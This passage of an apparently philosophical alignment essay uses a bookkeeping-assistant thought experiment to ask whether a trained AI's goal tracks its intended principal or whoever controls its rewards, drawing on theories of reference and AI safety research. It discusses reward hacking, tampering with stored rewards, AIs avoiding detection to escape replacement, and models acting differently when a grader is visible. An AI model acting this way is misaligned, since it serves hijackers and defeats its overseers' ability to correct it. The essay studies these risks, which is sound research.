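3. In some situation that could arise later, something else satisfies D and the intended referent does not.
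4. A capable agent in that situation notices what now satisfies D and acts on its goal.
5. So in that situation the agent serves a wrong satisfier, and it makes no mistake by its own lights.

An agent makes a mistake by its own standards when its action fails to serve the goal it actually has, usually because it believes something false. The assistant needn't believe anything false about Mallory. It is serving its goal, which is to do what the person who enters its scores wants, even if it knows that she stole the password and that the company would be appalled.

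The conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4. Premise 2 explains why nobody foresaw the problem. As long as only Alice fits D, an assistant that follows D behaves just like an assistant that follows Alice.

The argument about goals extends existing work on names, and the premises above have to support that extension. Kripke's Gödel example in *Naming and Necessity* is about names, and Kipper and Soysal do not apply their defence of descriptivism to goals.

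The two stories also differ in their timing. Schmidt had proved the theorem before anyone learned the name "Gödel", and speakers didn't know it. Mallory comes to fit D only after training. Premise 1 is therefore stronger than descriptivism. A description could fix the goal's object once, during training, and the goal would remain about Alice from then on, just as "Neptune" kept referring to the planet that Le Verrier's description had picked out. Under Premise 1, the description applies afresh in each new situation, which is the *de dicto* reading of the goal. A closer parallel to Kripke's story would be a company where Alice's deputy had secretly typed all the scores from the start, so that even a description that applied only once would have picked out the deputy.

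### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 doesn't require a trained network to contain a description in words. Kipper and Soysal treat a speaker's description as a pattern in how she revises her beliefs, and they explain how to tell the real pattern from a passing one. Suppose Carla uses "Gödel" for the person her community calls "Gödel". When she learns that this person won the Einstein award in 1951, and then that the winner wore glasses, she concludes that Gödel wore glasses. Her conclusion fits a pattern of using the name for the winner of the award, but that pattern is a passing one, because she would stop treating news about the winner as news about Gödel if she found out that someone else had won.

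We can adapt the same test to goals. Suppose the assistant takes its instructions from whoever sits in the accounts office. If it would turn to another building on learning that the scores now came from there, then the office was only a clue to what it was looking for. D is the description that the assistant's choices continue to follow whatever else it learns. This assumes that there is such a description. A network that has only a collection of habits may have no D, and then premise 1 is false of it. Such a network might still pay Mallory's invoices because they resemble invoices that earned high scores before, but that would be a different kind of failure.

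Premise 2 is an idealisation. A colleague may have covered for Alice while she was on holiday. Alice also fits many descriptions besides D, so we can't tell from her scores which of them the assistant has learned. But the argument requires only that the exceptions were too few or too harmless for training to correct the goal.

Premise 3 depends on the company's security. If only Alice could ever enter a score, a goal about whoever enters the scores would work as well in practice as a goal about Alice. That can't last, because Alice will retire. The company may then give Bob her job and the console, and it will want the assistant to serve him. So a change of satisfier isn't always a failure. Mallory is a wrong satisfier because the company never wanted the assistant to serve her, but D contains nothing about what the company wants. D is equally true of Bob after his appointment and Mallory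 after her theft.

One objection to premise 4 is that the agent might not notice the change. Suppose Mallory hides the theft well and the assistant keeps the books as Alice likes them. The company is happy, but the assistant is now failing at its own goal, because it is serving someone who no longer enters its scores. If the company makes the assistant better at working out where its scores come from, it will correct this mistake and start working for Mallory, so greater capability makes an agent with this kind of goal worse for its designers.

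A trained system may also have more than one aim. The assistant might care about accurate books for their own sake and refuse to pay fraudulent invoices whoever asks. The argument establishes only what the deferential goal favours, but the assistant's decision also depends on how much weight its other aims have. The argument therefore applies best to a system in which deference is the dominant aim, which is how some designers would like to build one.

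### From a refutation to a warning

Kripke used his story to refute descriptivism about names, which implies that the speaker refers to Schmidt. Similarly, if D alone determines the object of the assistant's goal, then the assistant serves Mallory. The company would like to follow Kripke and argue that the goal is really about Alice, so D alone can't determine its object.

For names, the way people correct themselves and learn from one another supported that reply. The company has no such evidence about the assistant. It wants the goal to be about Alice, but that isn't evidence of how the training turned out.

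If the assistant knowingly continues with Mallory, it resembles the man alone in a room who resolves to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem. Kripke conceded that this man refers to Schmidt. Descriptivism may then be true of the assistant's goal even if it is false of nearly every name. The result is as odd as before, but the oddness no longer counts against the theory. Instead, it gives designers a reason to avoid producing such a goal, or at least to check whether they have.

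### No community of speakers

Kripke's account of names relies on a chain of speakers who pass a name from one to the next. The assistant's goal pointer has no such chain behind it, and there is no conversation in which Alice can say, "That isn't who we mean." She could have objected by giving low scores, but Mallory has taken that ability from her.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's "Peano" can refer to Peano if the model belongs to a speech community that uses the name for him. One objection is that a model lacks the necessary intentions. They reply that the requirement can't be too demanding, because many ordinary speakers would fail if referring to Peano took the explicit thought "I'm using this word for whoever my community uses it for". A milder requirement would be only an implicit sense of belonging to a community and following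 its usage, which a small child can have.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, on Kripke's own view, speakers can borrow a name only if they intend to defer to the people it came from. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Hilary Putnam, who developed a similar theory for words like "water", also required such an intention. It adds that an inherited causal link to human usage might not be enough if learning or selection hasn't given the system functions that involve the world.

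Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe how words can refer even if whatever produced them intended nothing. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare falls into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. It refers derivatively, because the author of the original page was writing about him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that much of the text a language model generates can have meaning in this derivative way, even when the sentences are new.

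All of these views are about words, and even the most generous of them does little to show that the goal pointer refers to Alice. When the assistant writes "Alice approved this payment", its "Alice" may well refer to Alice. But the pointer is a connection that training made between the assistant's choices and a part of its world model, not a copy of anybody's word. The assistant could write sentences about Alice and still aim at whoever enters its scores.

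A goal that includes a public name might be an exception. If the assistant reads a standing instruction to serve Alice and adopts it as its goal, the goal could refer to Alice because the name does. The assistant would still need a way to tell who Alice is. If it assumes that Alice is whoever is at the console, it will obey Mallory by mistake when Mallory is there.

### Three reasons for obeying Mallory

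The assistant might want to do what Alice wants but believe that Mallory is Alice, because Mallory logs in under Alice's name. From outside, this mistake can look just like the failure in the restated argument, but here the assistant has a false belief and fails to achieve its own goal. The men who saw Smith raking leaves and took him for Jones made the same kind of mistake.

Or the assistant might want to do what the person who enters its scores wants. Mallory does enter them, so the assistant has made no mistake about her. Telling it that she isn't Alice gives it true information that is irrelevant to its goal.

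Alternatively, D may never have been the right account of the goal. Perhaps the assistant's goal is reward, whatever produces it, and it obeys Mallory because doing so is rewarded. Or perhaps it follows whoever has the job title "head of accounts" and Mallory has changed the staff list.

| Why the assistant obeys Mallory | Mistake by its own lights? | What it does on learning that she isn't Alice |
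| --- | --- | --- |
| It wants to serve Alice and takes Mallory for her | Yes | Stops obeying her |
| It wants to serve whoever enters its scores, and Mallory does | No | Carries on |
| It has some other goal, and D was the wrong account of it | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal |

If the assistant has mistaken Mallory for Alice, telling it the truth will make it stop obeying her. If it serves the person who enters its scores, it will carry on, but so will an assistant that simply wants reward. To tell those last two apart, the company would need a situation in which obeying the scorer and getting a high score required different actions.

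### Training as the link to Alice

The restated argument assumes that fitting D makes someone the object of the goal. Externalists about content deny that anything inside a system settles by itself what its states are about. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) develops this view for AI systems and uses an example from Timothy Williamson to show why fit is a poor guide. Alex believes he can read character from faces. He sees Bea and concludes that she has three traits. She has none of them, but Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, happens to have all three. Alex's thought is plainly about Bea, who is standing in front of him, but a theory based on best fit would imply that it is about Ceres.

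Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates a woman called Lucie as a high credit risk. They admit that Kripke's theory doesn't apply to it directly, because SmartCredit never named anything and has no intention to use a term as others do. They look for a more abstract pattern that humans and machines could share, and suggest that training can settle what a network's outputs are about, as an initial naming settles what a name refers to. On this view, SmartCredit's outputs are about high risk because its training scored them against cases that people had labelled "high risk".

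Suppose a programmer mislabels three people, A, B and C, as high risk. Has the training linked SmartCredit to being high risk, or to being either high risk or one of A, B and C? The answer depends on whether the link goes to what the labelled cases have in common or to what the programmer meant by the label. The same question arises for the bookkeeping assistant if a temporary worker entered three of its scores. The company would say that it meant Alice, but it isn't obvious that its intention takes priority over who actually entered the scores.

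Cappelen and Dever first consider the possibility that SmartCredit doesn't refer to Lucie in particular. It receives a huge collection of information, C, and its output might mean only "something satisfying C is high risk". People at the bank would then assume that Lucie satisfies C. The difference between this output and one about Lucie is the same as the difference between a goal about whoever fits D and a goal about Alice. Their alternative comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a body of information is about its dominant source, the thing that most of the important information came from. On this view, if the information in C came mainly from Lucie, the output is about her, even if some of that information is false.

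Cappelen and Dever don't discuss goal pointers or a stolen console, but their account extends easily to both. For months, nearly everything the assistant learned about its scorer came from Alice. She is the dominant source of that information, so on this account the pointer refers to her, even on the day Mallory sits down at the console. Premise 1 is then false, because the goal's object and the person who now satisfies D are different people.

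This result may change over time. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village, and many years later another man settles there. The villagers take the newcomer for the youth and call him "Turnip". At first they are mistaken, but as they get to know him, more and more of what they believe about "Turnip" comes from the newcomer, until the name refers to him. Mallory could replace Alice as the object of the assistant's goal in the same way if she stayed at the console long enough and the assistant continued to learn from her scores. An externalist of this kind would say that the assistant was mistaken about the object of its goal in the first week but not some months later.

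### The function of the pointer

Another group of externalist theories starts from a mental state's function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), supporters usually take a thing's function to be what it was selected for doing. The pineal gland's function is to secrete the hormone melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function but fails to perform it. A mental state can fail in the same way. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If her state were about whatever causes it, it would be about cats or small foxes and she could never be wrong, but if its function is to indicate cats, she is wrong about the fox.

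Some of these theories allow functions to come from learning or conditioning as well as from evolution, so they could apply to a trained network. Training kept the assistant's pointer because the pointer led to work that Alice liked. One could say that the pointer's function is to lead the assistant to Alice's wishes, and that it malfunctions when it leads to Mallory's. On that view, the restated argument's conclusion that there was no mistake would be false.

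But it is far from clear that the function concerns Alice. Cappelen and Dever report that Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about frogs. If the small, dark flying things in a frog's world are exactly the flies, selection seems to favour detecting small, dark flying things just as much as detecting flies. Likewise, training favoured finding out what the person who entered the scores wanted just as much as finding out what Alice wanted, since these were the same thing.

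*Teleosemantics*, a chapter in a book on biology and philosophy, sets out a theory that assigns content to a signal by how a system uses it. It describes monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. On this theory, each call means that the monkeys are in circumstances where the response would help them survive, such as the presence of a leopard, an eagle or a snake. The assistant responds to its pointer by adopting somebody's wishes. If getting good scores takes the place of survival, that response is appropriate whenever the pointer leads to the person who enters the scores, so the theory favours Mallory.

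What the pointer is about depends on the choice of standard. Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of purpose for an AI system, without choosing between them: its designers' intentions, whatever serves as survival for the system, and the joint purpose of the system and the people who use it. The designers' intentions would make the pointer about Alice, while the system's own survival would make it about whoever controls its training. Some versions of the theory also count only recent selection, to allow for cases like the penguin, whose flippers no longer have the function of flight. On those versions, Mallory could give the pointer a new function by continuing to score the assistant's work. Theories of function can therefore support the claim that the assistant is in error, but only with further assumptions that the training doesn't supply.

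### Whether a verdict about reference changes conduct

Suppose the externalists are right and the pointer still refers to Alice. Would the assistant then refuse to pay Mallory's invoices?

Cappelen and Dever describe a network on a computer in Oslo that learns from many photographs of ducks, so its outputs are about ducks. Its owners email a copy to a computer in Austin. Whether the copy's outputs are also about ducks depends on whether copying a program preserves reference, which Cappelen and Dever don't settle. Either way, the copy will sort photographs just as the original does.

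Supporters of functional theories generally accept that two physical duplicates can differ in what their states refer to, because they have different histories. If two such duplicates of the assistant are at the same console with the same inputs, the theory may imply that one has a goal about Alice and the other a goal about Mallory. Their computations are the same, so they will treat the invoices the same way, apart from any randomness in how they run. History affects what a system does only through what it has left in the system and its surroundings. Cappelen and Dever say something similar about people, that the original naming that began a causal chain doesn't make a walker turn left rather than right.

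On their theory, reference is even less suited to controlling conduct. They hold that the right account of an AI system's content is the one that gives its human interpreters the most knowledge. Which source of information counts as dominant depends partly on what those interpreters care about, so what the system's stored information refers to can change while the information itself stays the same. If the company's concerns determine that the pointer is about Alice, that doesn't protect the company's bank account, because nothing in the assistant has to change for the pointer to be about her.

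The verdict does affect what counts as an error. In another of their examples, a bank uses a network to predict which loans will default, then retrains it to avoid the most expensive mistakes. The retrained network may approve more loans that go on to default. It has become less accurate if its "yes" still means "safe from default", but it may not have if "yes" now means "safe from costly default". The network's decisions and the bank's profits are the same on either reading. Likewise, theorists can call the assistant's obedience to Mallory a malfunction or the successful pursuit of a bad goal, but Mallory's invoices get paid either way.

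This argument may seem to rule out explaining people's actions by what they want, which we do all the time. Lederman and Mahowald discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them. On this view, what a goal is about does fit how the system behaves, but the behaviour is the evidence for what the goal is about. If an assistant knew about the theft and kept paying, its behaviour would be hard to explain by a desire to serve Alice. The company therefore couldn't first decide that the goal was about Alice and then predict that the payments would stop.

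A disposition to respond to the fact that Mallory isn't Alice would make a difference. Kipper and Soysal give the example of Fritz, who has named his pet aardvark "Napoleon" and learns that the aardvark he is walking is a different animal. If he gives up the belief that he is walking Napoleon, he is still using the name for the aardvark he originally named. If he doesn't, the original naming no longer affects how he uses the name. They offer this as a test of what a speaker means, but a similar test can apply to the assistant's choices. If the assistant stops paying when it learns about the theft, its goal is tied to Alice, or at least to something that Mallory lacks. If it learns everything about the theft and continues to pay, no such tie affects its actions, even if a causal chain leads from its pointer back to Alice.

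The restated argument can therefore do without a theory of reference. It can replace premise 1 with the claim that the agent's choices follow whatever the agent believes satisfies D, and that no further information about that thing makes them stop. The conclusion is then that a capable agent will serve Mallory and keep serving her after it learns who she is. An externalist can accept all of this and add that the assistant is wrong about the object of its goal. But to correct that error, the company would have to change what the assistant responds to. Explaining the facts to the assistant wouldn't be enough, as it would be if the assistant had merely mistaken Mallory for Alice.

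## What "the source of my reward" can pick out

If "the source of my reward" means "the person who enters my scores", it is easy to see who fits the description after Mallory's theft. But entering scores is one stage in a process that starts with what the company wants and ends with a change to the assistant's parameters. Every stage contributes to the reward, so a system could learn to treat any of them as the source.

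### From the company's intention to the weight update

The company wants accurate books, kept the way Alice likes them. To keep her scoring consistent, Alice writes a page of criteria, such as two points off for a missing receipt. The criteria don't cover otherwise correct invoices from a firm that doesn't exist, so "what the company wants" and "what the criteria require" can already call for different bookkeeping.

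Next, someone or something has to apply the criteria. So far Alice has done this, but developers who need more scores than a person can type often train a reward model, a separate network that predicts the score a person would give. If the company trained one, "the source of my reward" could refer either to Alice, from whom the reward model learned, or to the reward model, which produces each score.

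The score is then stored as a number, possibly in more than one place. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes the reward in the log from the reward that the training algorithm uses. If an AI wanted the reward used in training and found a bug that let it overwrite that number, it would do so even if its work failed every test and the logged reward stayed low. An engineer reading the log would see a bad score, while training would strengthen the behaviour as if it had scored very well.

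Finally, the algorithm adjusts the parameters, also called weights. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers it quite plausible that an AI could want high scores from a grader without caring whether it influences the weights that developers deploy. Such an AI would be happy with a 10 that the algorithm never used to update the weights, but an AI that wanted training to reinforce its behaviour would not be.

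The candidates Hubinger lists in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* belong to different stages of this process. "Whatever this computer encodes" picks out something near the stored number. "Whatever the human sitting in that chair says" picks out whoever is at the console, while "whatever this human says" picks out one person wherever she sits. "Whatever Bob the head of the company says" is closer to the company's intention, but it is ambiguous about whether the system should follow Bob or his successor when Bob leaves.

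### Descriptions that agree in training

Let w be a situation, and let d(w) be the satisfier of the description D in that situation. Let h be the intended referent, in this case Alice. Training covers only some situations, w₁ to wₙ. If the assistant serves whoever satisfies D and always does well, the company can conclude at most that

d(wᵢ) = h, for i = 1, …, n.

The training sample doesn't determine what d(w) is in any situation outside it. Suppose d′(w) satisfies a second description, and d′(wᵢ) = d(wᵢ) throughout training. Two equally capable assistants, one with each description, would serve the same party in every training situation. They would do the same work and earn the same reward, so the reward would not favor either description.

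The company may not even be justified in concluding that d(wᵢ) = h. The description "the scoring program" never picks out Alice, but an assistant that served the program would do exactly what she liked as long as the program passed on her scores unchanged. So good performance in training shows only that serving d(wᵢ) required the same bookkeeping as serving Alice.

The table below shows who or what satisfies each of four descriptions in four situations. In the first, normal use, Alice types the scores and the program passes them on. In the second, Mallory takes Alice's place at the console. In the third, Alice is back at the console, but Mallory has altered the program to ignore Alice's scores and reward payments to Mallory's company. In the fourth, Alice and the original program both work normally, but the assistant replaces the stored scores with 10s.

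| Description | Normal use | Mallory at the console | Altered scoring program | The assistant writes its own scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the person the company appointed to review my work" | Alice | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| "the person typing at the scoring console" | Alice | Mallory | Alice | Alice |
| "the scoring program" | The program, passing on Alice's scores | The program, passing on Mallory's scores | The altered program, which favours Mallory | The program, passing on Alice's scores |
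| "whoever decides the number that training uses" | Alice | Mallory | Mallory | The assistant |

In normal use, all four descriptions lead to the same work. In the other situations, a description that picks out a later stage of the process goes wrong more often, because interference at an earlier stage carries through to it. To mislead an assistant that follows the person at the console, someone has to get to the console. An assistant that follows whoever decides the final number can be misled by tampering at any stage, and it may have a reason to do the tampering itself. The description in the top row still works under all three kinds of interference, but a corrupt manager could appoint Mallory, who would then fit that description too.

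Observing more normal use won't show the company which description its assistant has learned. *From personas to intentions* recommends looking inside the model, or intervening so that the possible motives conflict. In his talk, Hubinger suggests one such intervention, changing the bits in the computer while the human's instructions stay the same. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give models made-up beliefs that the grader prefers one thing and the user or developer the opposite, then test whose preference a model follows.

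It is harder to use such a situation to correct the assistant. Suppose the company has a temporary worker sit at the console and ask for careless books, then replaces his scores with Alice's before training uses them. An assistant that follows the person at the console will do badly, and training will change it. But an assistant that follows whoever decides the scores that training uses will do very well, because using Alice's scores to reward the right behaviour also makes her fit that wrong description.

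### Why no label can count against "what people labelled as good"

Abram Demski gives a more general argument in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. He imagines teaching a system to build bridges by showing it examples. A network could learn to recognise bridge-building from camera images, but the system could then satisfy this recogniser by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The trainers can label this trick as a failure, but they can't think of every such trick in advance, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the recogniser stays the same.

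Demski then considers a better design, in which the system first builds a model of the physical world by learning only to predict what will happen. A separate classifier then learns which states of the modelled world count as building a bridge. The video no longer works, because the model contains a screen but no bridge. The trainers could reasonably hope that the system would also reject tricks nobody had thought of, and for the right reason.

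But people labelled the examples, and the system can model their labelling as another event in the world. The classifier could learn the condition "recorded as an example for this system, and labelled by humans as building a bridge". Demski stresses that he means the particular situations in the training data, not whatever humans would label as building a bridge if asked.

Suppose Alice labels 10,000 ledger entries "good" or "bad" and makes 30 mistakes. The intended concept, good bookkeeping, disagrees with her labels 30 times, while the condition "recorded for this system and labelled good" never does, because it is defined by the labels. If Alice had made no mistakes, the two would have fitted equally well. So the unwanted condition always fits the labels at least as well as the intended concept does.

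To rule out the unwanted condition, the company would need an entry that Alice had labelled good but that wasn't good. Some of her mistakes may be entries like this. But to teach the assistant that such an entry is bad, she has to change its label to "bad", and then it no longer meets the unwanted condition either. Demski's point is that nobody can label an example as both positive and negative.

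This result is stronger than the one in the table. The company can separate "Alice" from "the person at the console" by finding a situation where they differ, but it can't separate good bookkeeping from "labelled good" by adding labels of any kind. A comment on the post gives the example of an AI that learns piano in a green room. If the AI treats the green walls as part of playing the piano, a lesson in a blue room will correct it. If it treats "being in a room chosen for my training" as part of playing the piano, no lesson will help, because every new room is also chosen for its training.

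The same problem arises when training uses reward instead of labels. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions, points out that developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. It adds that whenever a model sees a conflict between what earns reward and what its developers intend, training reinforces choosing reward, unless the model is wrong about what earns it. The wrong goal can therefore earn more reward than the intended one. If Alice's 30 mistakes are wrong scores instead of wrong labels, an assistant that can predict them will earn more by aiming for a high score than by keeping good books.

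Demski shows that no set of labels excludes the unwanted condition, but not that a system will learn it. The condition would also be a strange goal, because none of next month's ledger entries is in the training data. An assistant that held strictly to it would have nothing to aim at unless it got somebody to record and label its new work. Another comment on the post suggests a more practical version, in which the AI aims at whatever would make a person include something among the examples. That AI might produce things designed to overwhelm the judgement of anyone who looked at them.

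Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases in which nobody is labelling anything. This gives the system a different kind of feedback, rather than more labels of the old kind.

### What could favour one description

When several descriptions earn the same reward, something other than the reward determines which one the system learns, and it needn't be chance. Hubinger describes training a network on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another, then swapping the colours. Colour and shape were equally good guides in training, but the network always goes by colour.

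Hubinger also mentions research that supports the opposite conclusion. Researchers repeated the last stage of training for a language model called BERT several times on the same data. Some of the models handled new tasks in very similar ways, but others differed completely. If goals develop like this, two assistants that Alice had trained identically could end up with goals fixed by different descriptions.

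Simplicity may favour some descriptions over others. Hubinger assumes that a system with a pointing goal has to store the simplest description that always picks out the right target, and there may be many to choose from. In his Bible analogy, there can be more than one Martin Luther, because two copies of the Bible with the same text serve equally well. He expected the simplest description to refer to something familiar, such as a person, rather than to the reward signal. Robert Kirk, in a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that a system's goals and its world model probably share the same representations. If the world model already contains a single concept of the training objective, a goal can refer to that concept with very little added complexity. "Whatever training rewards" might then be no more complicated than "whatever Alice wants".

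One could object that the difficulty has only moved to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In an exchange in *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, one side argues that a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, so the model must already have learned to distinguish those possibilities during pretraining. The other side agrees but replies that pretraining uses about 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, which contain more information than the network can store. Some information is much easier to learn than other information. Even if the total difficulty is the same, a concept the model has already learned in pretraining may be easy to use in a later stage of training.

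According to *Demand characteristics*, pretraining teaches models about reward models, alignment evaluations and training with human feedback. They can therefore reason about what somebody is evaluating instead of just doing the task, and reinforcement learning can amplify this reasoning because it happens to produce outputs that score well. This would make the reward process more salient to a modern language model than it was to the imaginary coin-collecting network in Hubinger's talk, which started with only a crude detector.

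Other concepts from pretraining could make a model more likely to pick out a person. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports research suggesting that AIs think of their own behaviour in human-like terms. A model that thinks of itself as something like an employee might find "my supervisor" a more natural description than "whatever sets my reward". The two ideas could also merge. *Fitness-Seekers* describes a possible AI that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that the user wants whatever earns reward. It would mostly behave like a reward-seeker, though it might behave better if somebody convinced it that the user wanted something else.

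*Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context, because it reinforces widely applicable patterns more often. If the assistant also learned to write letters and book travel, and a different person scored each task, the description "whoever scores this" would be useful in all of them, while "Alice" would be useful only in the bookkeeping.

These considerations favour different descriptions, and it is hard to say how much weight each should have. A phrase that is short in English may be complicated for a network to represent. The preferred description may also change during training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that one model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training continued.

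Developers could try to influence the outcome. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* addresses the worry that flawed training will reward a model for reward hacking, or getting high scores in ways the developers didn't intend. It tentatively proposes that developers make a "bespoke bundle of benign reward-seeking traits" the most likely thing for the model to learn from this, rather than something more dangerous.

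### Seeking reward, return or influence

The description in a reward-seeking goal picks out something to get rather than someone to obey, but it can be just as ambiguous. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen distinguishes three things such an AI might want: high reward on the current episode, high return on its current action, or influence over the work AIs do in deployment. He calls AIs with this general kind of goal fitness-seekers.

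Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, which may not be the same as one continuous session. Suppose the assistant enters an invoice and then, in the same session, checks its entry for mistakes. If Alice scores the entry and the check separately, they belong to different episodes. While it is checking, an assistant that seeks high reward on the episode has no reason to protect the score for the entry, so it will report its own mistakes if Alice rewards it for finding them.

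The return on an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly future rewards lose value. Basic forms of reinforcement learning strengthen each action in proportion to its return. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, and Mallen notes that every action then has a return equal to that reward. If Alice gives 8 for a finished statement and there is no discounting, each step that led to it has a return of 8. An AI that wants high reward on the episode and an AI that wants a high return on its current action will act the same way.

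They can differ if developers adjust the return on each step separately. Mallen discusses a training method that adds an approval score to the return on each action. Suppose the assistant can begin a statement plainly, which earns no approval points and leads to a final score of 8. Or it can begin with an impressive but unhelpful chart, which earns 3 approval points and leads to a final score of 6. The chart has the higher return, 9 against 8, so an AI that cares only about the return on its current action will choose it. An AI that cares about the final score will begin plainly.

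An AI that seeks influence in deployment will give up reward if that helps it become the one doing the work. Mallen describes an experiment, called an honest test, that could distinguish this AI from one that wants reward on the current episode. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its weights and its training process inside an isolated container. In theory, an AI that wants reward will set its reward to the maximum, even though it understands that the developers may then decide not to deploy it. An AI that wants influence will turn the offer down and behave well.

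The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and Mallen thinks the AI quite likely won't. A deeper problem he raises is that an AI that did well throughout training by trying to get high reward might then face, for the first time, a situation where getting high reward would lead developers to replace it. Mallen finds it natural to imagine that such an AI would want to avoid being noticed and replaced. High reward had always led to more influence in ordinary training, so training never settled whether the AI was after reward or influence.

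Mallen presents these as idealised cases with blurred boundaries and doesn't expect real AIs to have such clear-cut motives. Even so, a developer who knows only that an AI "wants reward" can't predict what it will do in the honest test.

### When nothing fits, or several things do

d(w) is defined only if exactly one thing fits the description. If nothing fits, or if several things do, descriptivism alone doesn't determine what the agent will aim at.

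Suppose the company stops training the assistant and sells a copy to a florist. Nobody scores its work anymore, including Alice. "The person who enters my scores" now fits nobody, but "the person who entered my scores" still fits Alice. Both descriptions fit her during training, so training did not distinguish between them.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers an AI that wants high reward and then gets striking evidence that no reward is available. Its behavior is then "quite underdetermined", possibly even from its own point of view. It might act on the chance that it is still in training, or fall back on its other motives. It might also reflect on what it should pursue now, and that reflection could go in unpredictable directions.

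The assistant might keep treating the florist's shop as a possible training exercise, no matter how strong the evidence against this became. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen calls this conditioning on being in training. In theory, we might expect it because an AI that stops trying when it wrongly believes training is over will lose reward. But training's pressure against stopping too early may be weak. If the AI was never as confident during training that it had been deployed as it will be in the florist's shop, training may have had few chances to correct this mistake.

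An assistant that doesn't condition in this way will give its other motives more influence once it believes training has ended. If the assistant also cares about accurate books, the florist might get a more honest bookkeeper than the company had, but if it has some ambition of its own, the florist might get something worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study in which a model trained on badly designed tasks refused harmful requests unless researchers told it it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. A goal that refers to something only when there is a grader would explain this, but so would habits the model learned on graded tasks and used only on them.

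Several things can also fit the description at once. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" for a reward model in training, for whatever scores the model in an evaluation, and for a monitor that watches it after deployment. If the florist installs a program to check payments, an assistant whose goal concerns "whatever is judging my work" again has something to serve, even though the program does not affect the assistant's weights.

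A model might also distinguish between its graders. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that it could learn that graders check for X on one kind of task and for Y on another. Training it to behave well on the first kind of task would then be unlikely to affect its behavior on the second. Suppose Alice scores the assistant's invoices and a colleague scores its payroll, so each is the source of some of its reward. If they disagree about a payment that falls under both, the assistant could follow whoever will score this piece of work, whoever has given it the most scores so far, or whoever is easier to please. Each of these descriptions is more specific than "the source of my reward", and unless Alice and her colleague disagreed during training, the scores gave the assistant no reason to learn one rather than another.

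## When the agent itself fits the description

Mallory had to steal a password before she fitted the description in the bookkeeping assistant's goal. A capable assistant might itself change who fits the description. If its goal concerns whoever or whatever decides its scores, it can compare a future where Alice stays at the console with one where somebody more generous replaces her, or one where the assistant enters the scores itself. If one of those futures satisfies its goal better, the assistant has a reason to make it happen.

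In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. They ask which designs give a reinforcement learning agent an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward channel. The agents they analyse maximise reward by design, so the analysis applies to a trained network only if training has given it a similar aim.

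### The parts an agent can tamper with

Wireheading takes its name from experiments on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. A rat could push a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. The rats soon pushed the bar so compulsively that they neglected food and sleep.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) classifies wireheading by which part of the reward process the agent corrupts. The assistant could overwrite the reward signal, the stored number. It could rewrite the reward function, the program that turns information about its work into that number, so that every ledger earns a 10. It could feed the unchanged program a falsified ledger. Or, if the reward depended on the assistant's beliefs about the ledger, it could edit those beliefs.

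Majha and colleagues simulated agents that could tamper with the signal, the function or the observations. The agents moved around grids of 7 to 20 squares a side, looking for a tile that gave reward. Each grid also had a blue tile that corrupted the signal, the function or the observations. In one version, stepping on the blue tile set every later reward to about 10¹⁶, far more than an agent could earn without tampering. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed this opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently took it. The researchers had programmed the agents to maximise reward, so the result confirms that such agents can find the shortcut, but it isn't evidence that other systems would seek it.

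Majha and colleagues distinguish wireheading from specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without tampering with anything. For example, an AI that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle one spot and collect points there, while the scoring program worked as its programmers had written it.

### Two ways to score a future

Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and let Θₜ be the reward function in place at that time. R(S; Θ) is the reward that the function Θ gives to the state S. An agent that is choosing a plan at time k, and looking ahead to time m, could rank its plans by this sum:

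Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), for t = k + 1 to m.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent that does this a standard agent. It adds up the rewards it will receive, and each day's reward comes from whatever function is in place that day. Another agent could rank the same plans by a different sum:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), for t = k + 1 to m.

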